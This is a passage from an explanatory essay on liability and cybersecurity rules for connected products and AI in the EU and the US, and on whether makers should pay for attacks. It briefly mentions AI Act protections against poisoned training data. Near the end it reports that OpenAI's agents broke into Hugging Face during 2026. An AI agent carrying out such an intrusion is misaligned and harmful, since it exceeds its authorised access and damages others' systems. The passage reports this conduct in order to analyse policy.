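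From December 2027, makers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep the attack surface small and repair flaws without delay. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, but liability under the directive can last ten years. On a literal reading, a maker that stops sending updates after five years remains responsible for the missing ones if it can still send them.

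The two laws work together, because breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective. For about a year, though, people hurt by new products will be able to use the new liability rules but not cite most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, which won't yet apply.

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing attacks on models themselves. Providers of high-risk AI must protect it against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. They must also make it resistant to faults, for example with a backup or a safe fallback. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, and much of what that means is left to technical standards and the authorities. An ordinary home robot may not count as high-risk. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation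 delayed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act by 16 months.

Vehicles have had such rules for longer. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The maker must protect updates from tampering, and a car must return to its old software or a safe state if an update fails. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its electronics didn't meet the requirements. But approval doesn't guarantee that a car is secure. The modules that unlocked Full Self-Driving also worked on some Teslas in Europe, although some of those cars may predate the rules.

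### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive. Product liability there is mostly state law, made largely by judges. In most states, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, but someone who claims the design was defective often has to show that a safer alternative was practical.

American courts look mainly at the product as the maker sold it. Many recognise a duty to warn customers about dangers discovered later, but few impose a general duty to repair old products, so a missing security update is a weaker basis for a claim than in the EU. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as one, but that decision doesn't bind other courts. A criminal's act can also end the maker's responsibility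 if the maker could not have foreseen it, though years of published attacks make it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

Claims tend to fail when there is no injury. Owners of vehicles affected by the 2015 Jeep research sued Fiat Chrysler, arguing that they had paid too much for vulnerable cars. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022 because they had not backed up that loss with evidence.

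Federal law is stricter about preventing attacks on medical devices. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for a new connected device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. They must also provide patches, and do so as soon as possible for critical flaws. Devices approved earlier are mostly exempt until their makers change them enough to need a new application. Federal approval can also limit compensation. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most rigorous form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, so a patient hurt by a hacked implant might have no claim against a maker that followed the federal requirements.

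The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has taken a different approach by restricting products based on where they come from. It restricted foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign robots in 2026. New models of radio equipment need FCC approval before they can be sold, and products on the agency's list of security risks can't get it. The government said it restricted the drones because of concerns about surveillance, data theft and attacks on American territory. DJI, the largest drone maker, replied that the government had published no evidence against it and called the decision protectionist.

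The evidence on robots partly supports both sides. The flaws in Unitree's machines were serious, and a foreign maker that controls its robots' updates could be forced to misuse them. But SharkNinja, which set its vacuums' permissions too broadly, is American, so a country-of-origin rule would not have caught its mistake, while a rule on permissions or updates could have. A country-of-origin rule also doesn't help people who already own a vulnerable robot, and who may find repairs harder to get if the maker leaves the market.

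### Should makers pay for a criminal's act?

There are understandable objections to making them pay. A locksmith doesn't compensate the victims of every burglary, and a determined attacker may still breach a system whose maker took every reasonable precaution. Liability would also raise costs for customers and small firms. In the European Parliament in October 2026, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari opposed new AI liability rules, arguing that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk", as Stanciuc reports.

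The lock comparison also supports the other side, because the maker of a lock that opens with any key should answer for the defect. Likewise, under the directive the maker pays only if the product was less safe than people could expect, and the attacker's crime then doesn't excuse the defect. The maker also chooses the design, controls the updates and can spread the cost over every sale, while a visitor with a broken wrist can do none of this. This seems the better argument, as long as courts don't treat every successful attack as proof of a defect.

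The development-risk defence divides opinion more evenly. Its supporters argue that companies can't insure against dangers nobody could have known about, and that they would release fewer new products without the defence. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected it for this kind of technology. The EU kept it but let member states depart from it within limits. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Even where the law keeps the defence, it may become harder to use as AI tools find more flaws at lower cost, because makers must prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

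Insurance can ensure there is money to pay victims. The Expert Group thought compulsory insurance was more suitable when harm was more frequent or severe and the operator was less able to pay. The directive doesn't require insurance. An Italian draft decree on damage from AI would let victims claim directly from an insurer but would not require anyone to be insured, according to NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*.

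Robots that share a server are especially hard to insure, because the whole fleet could fail at once and insurers need enough money to cover that. They will probably charge more, cap the payout or exclude attacks that cause such failures. The Expert Group suggested compensation funds for victims with valid claims that nobody can pay, and the directive allows member states to set them up.

The attacker may also be an AI system. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The directive covers such cases poorly, because it applies only to products that someone has supplied or put into commercial use, and a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that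 recent incidents have raised this problem. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development as well.
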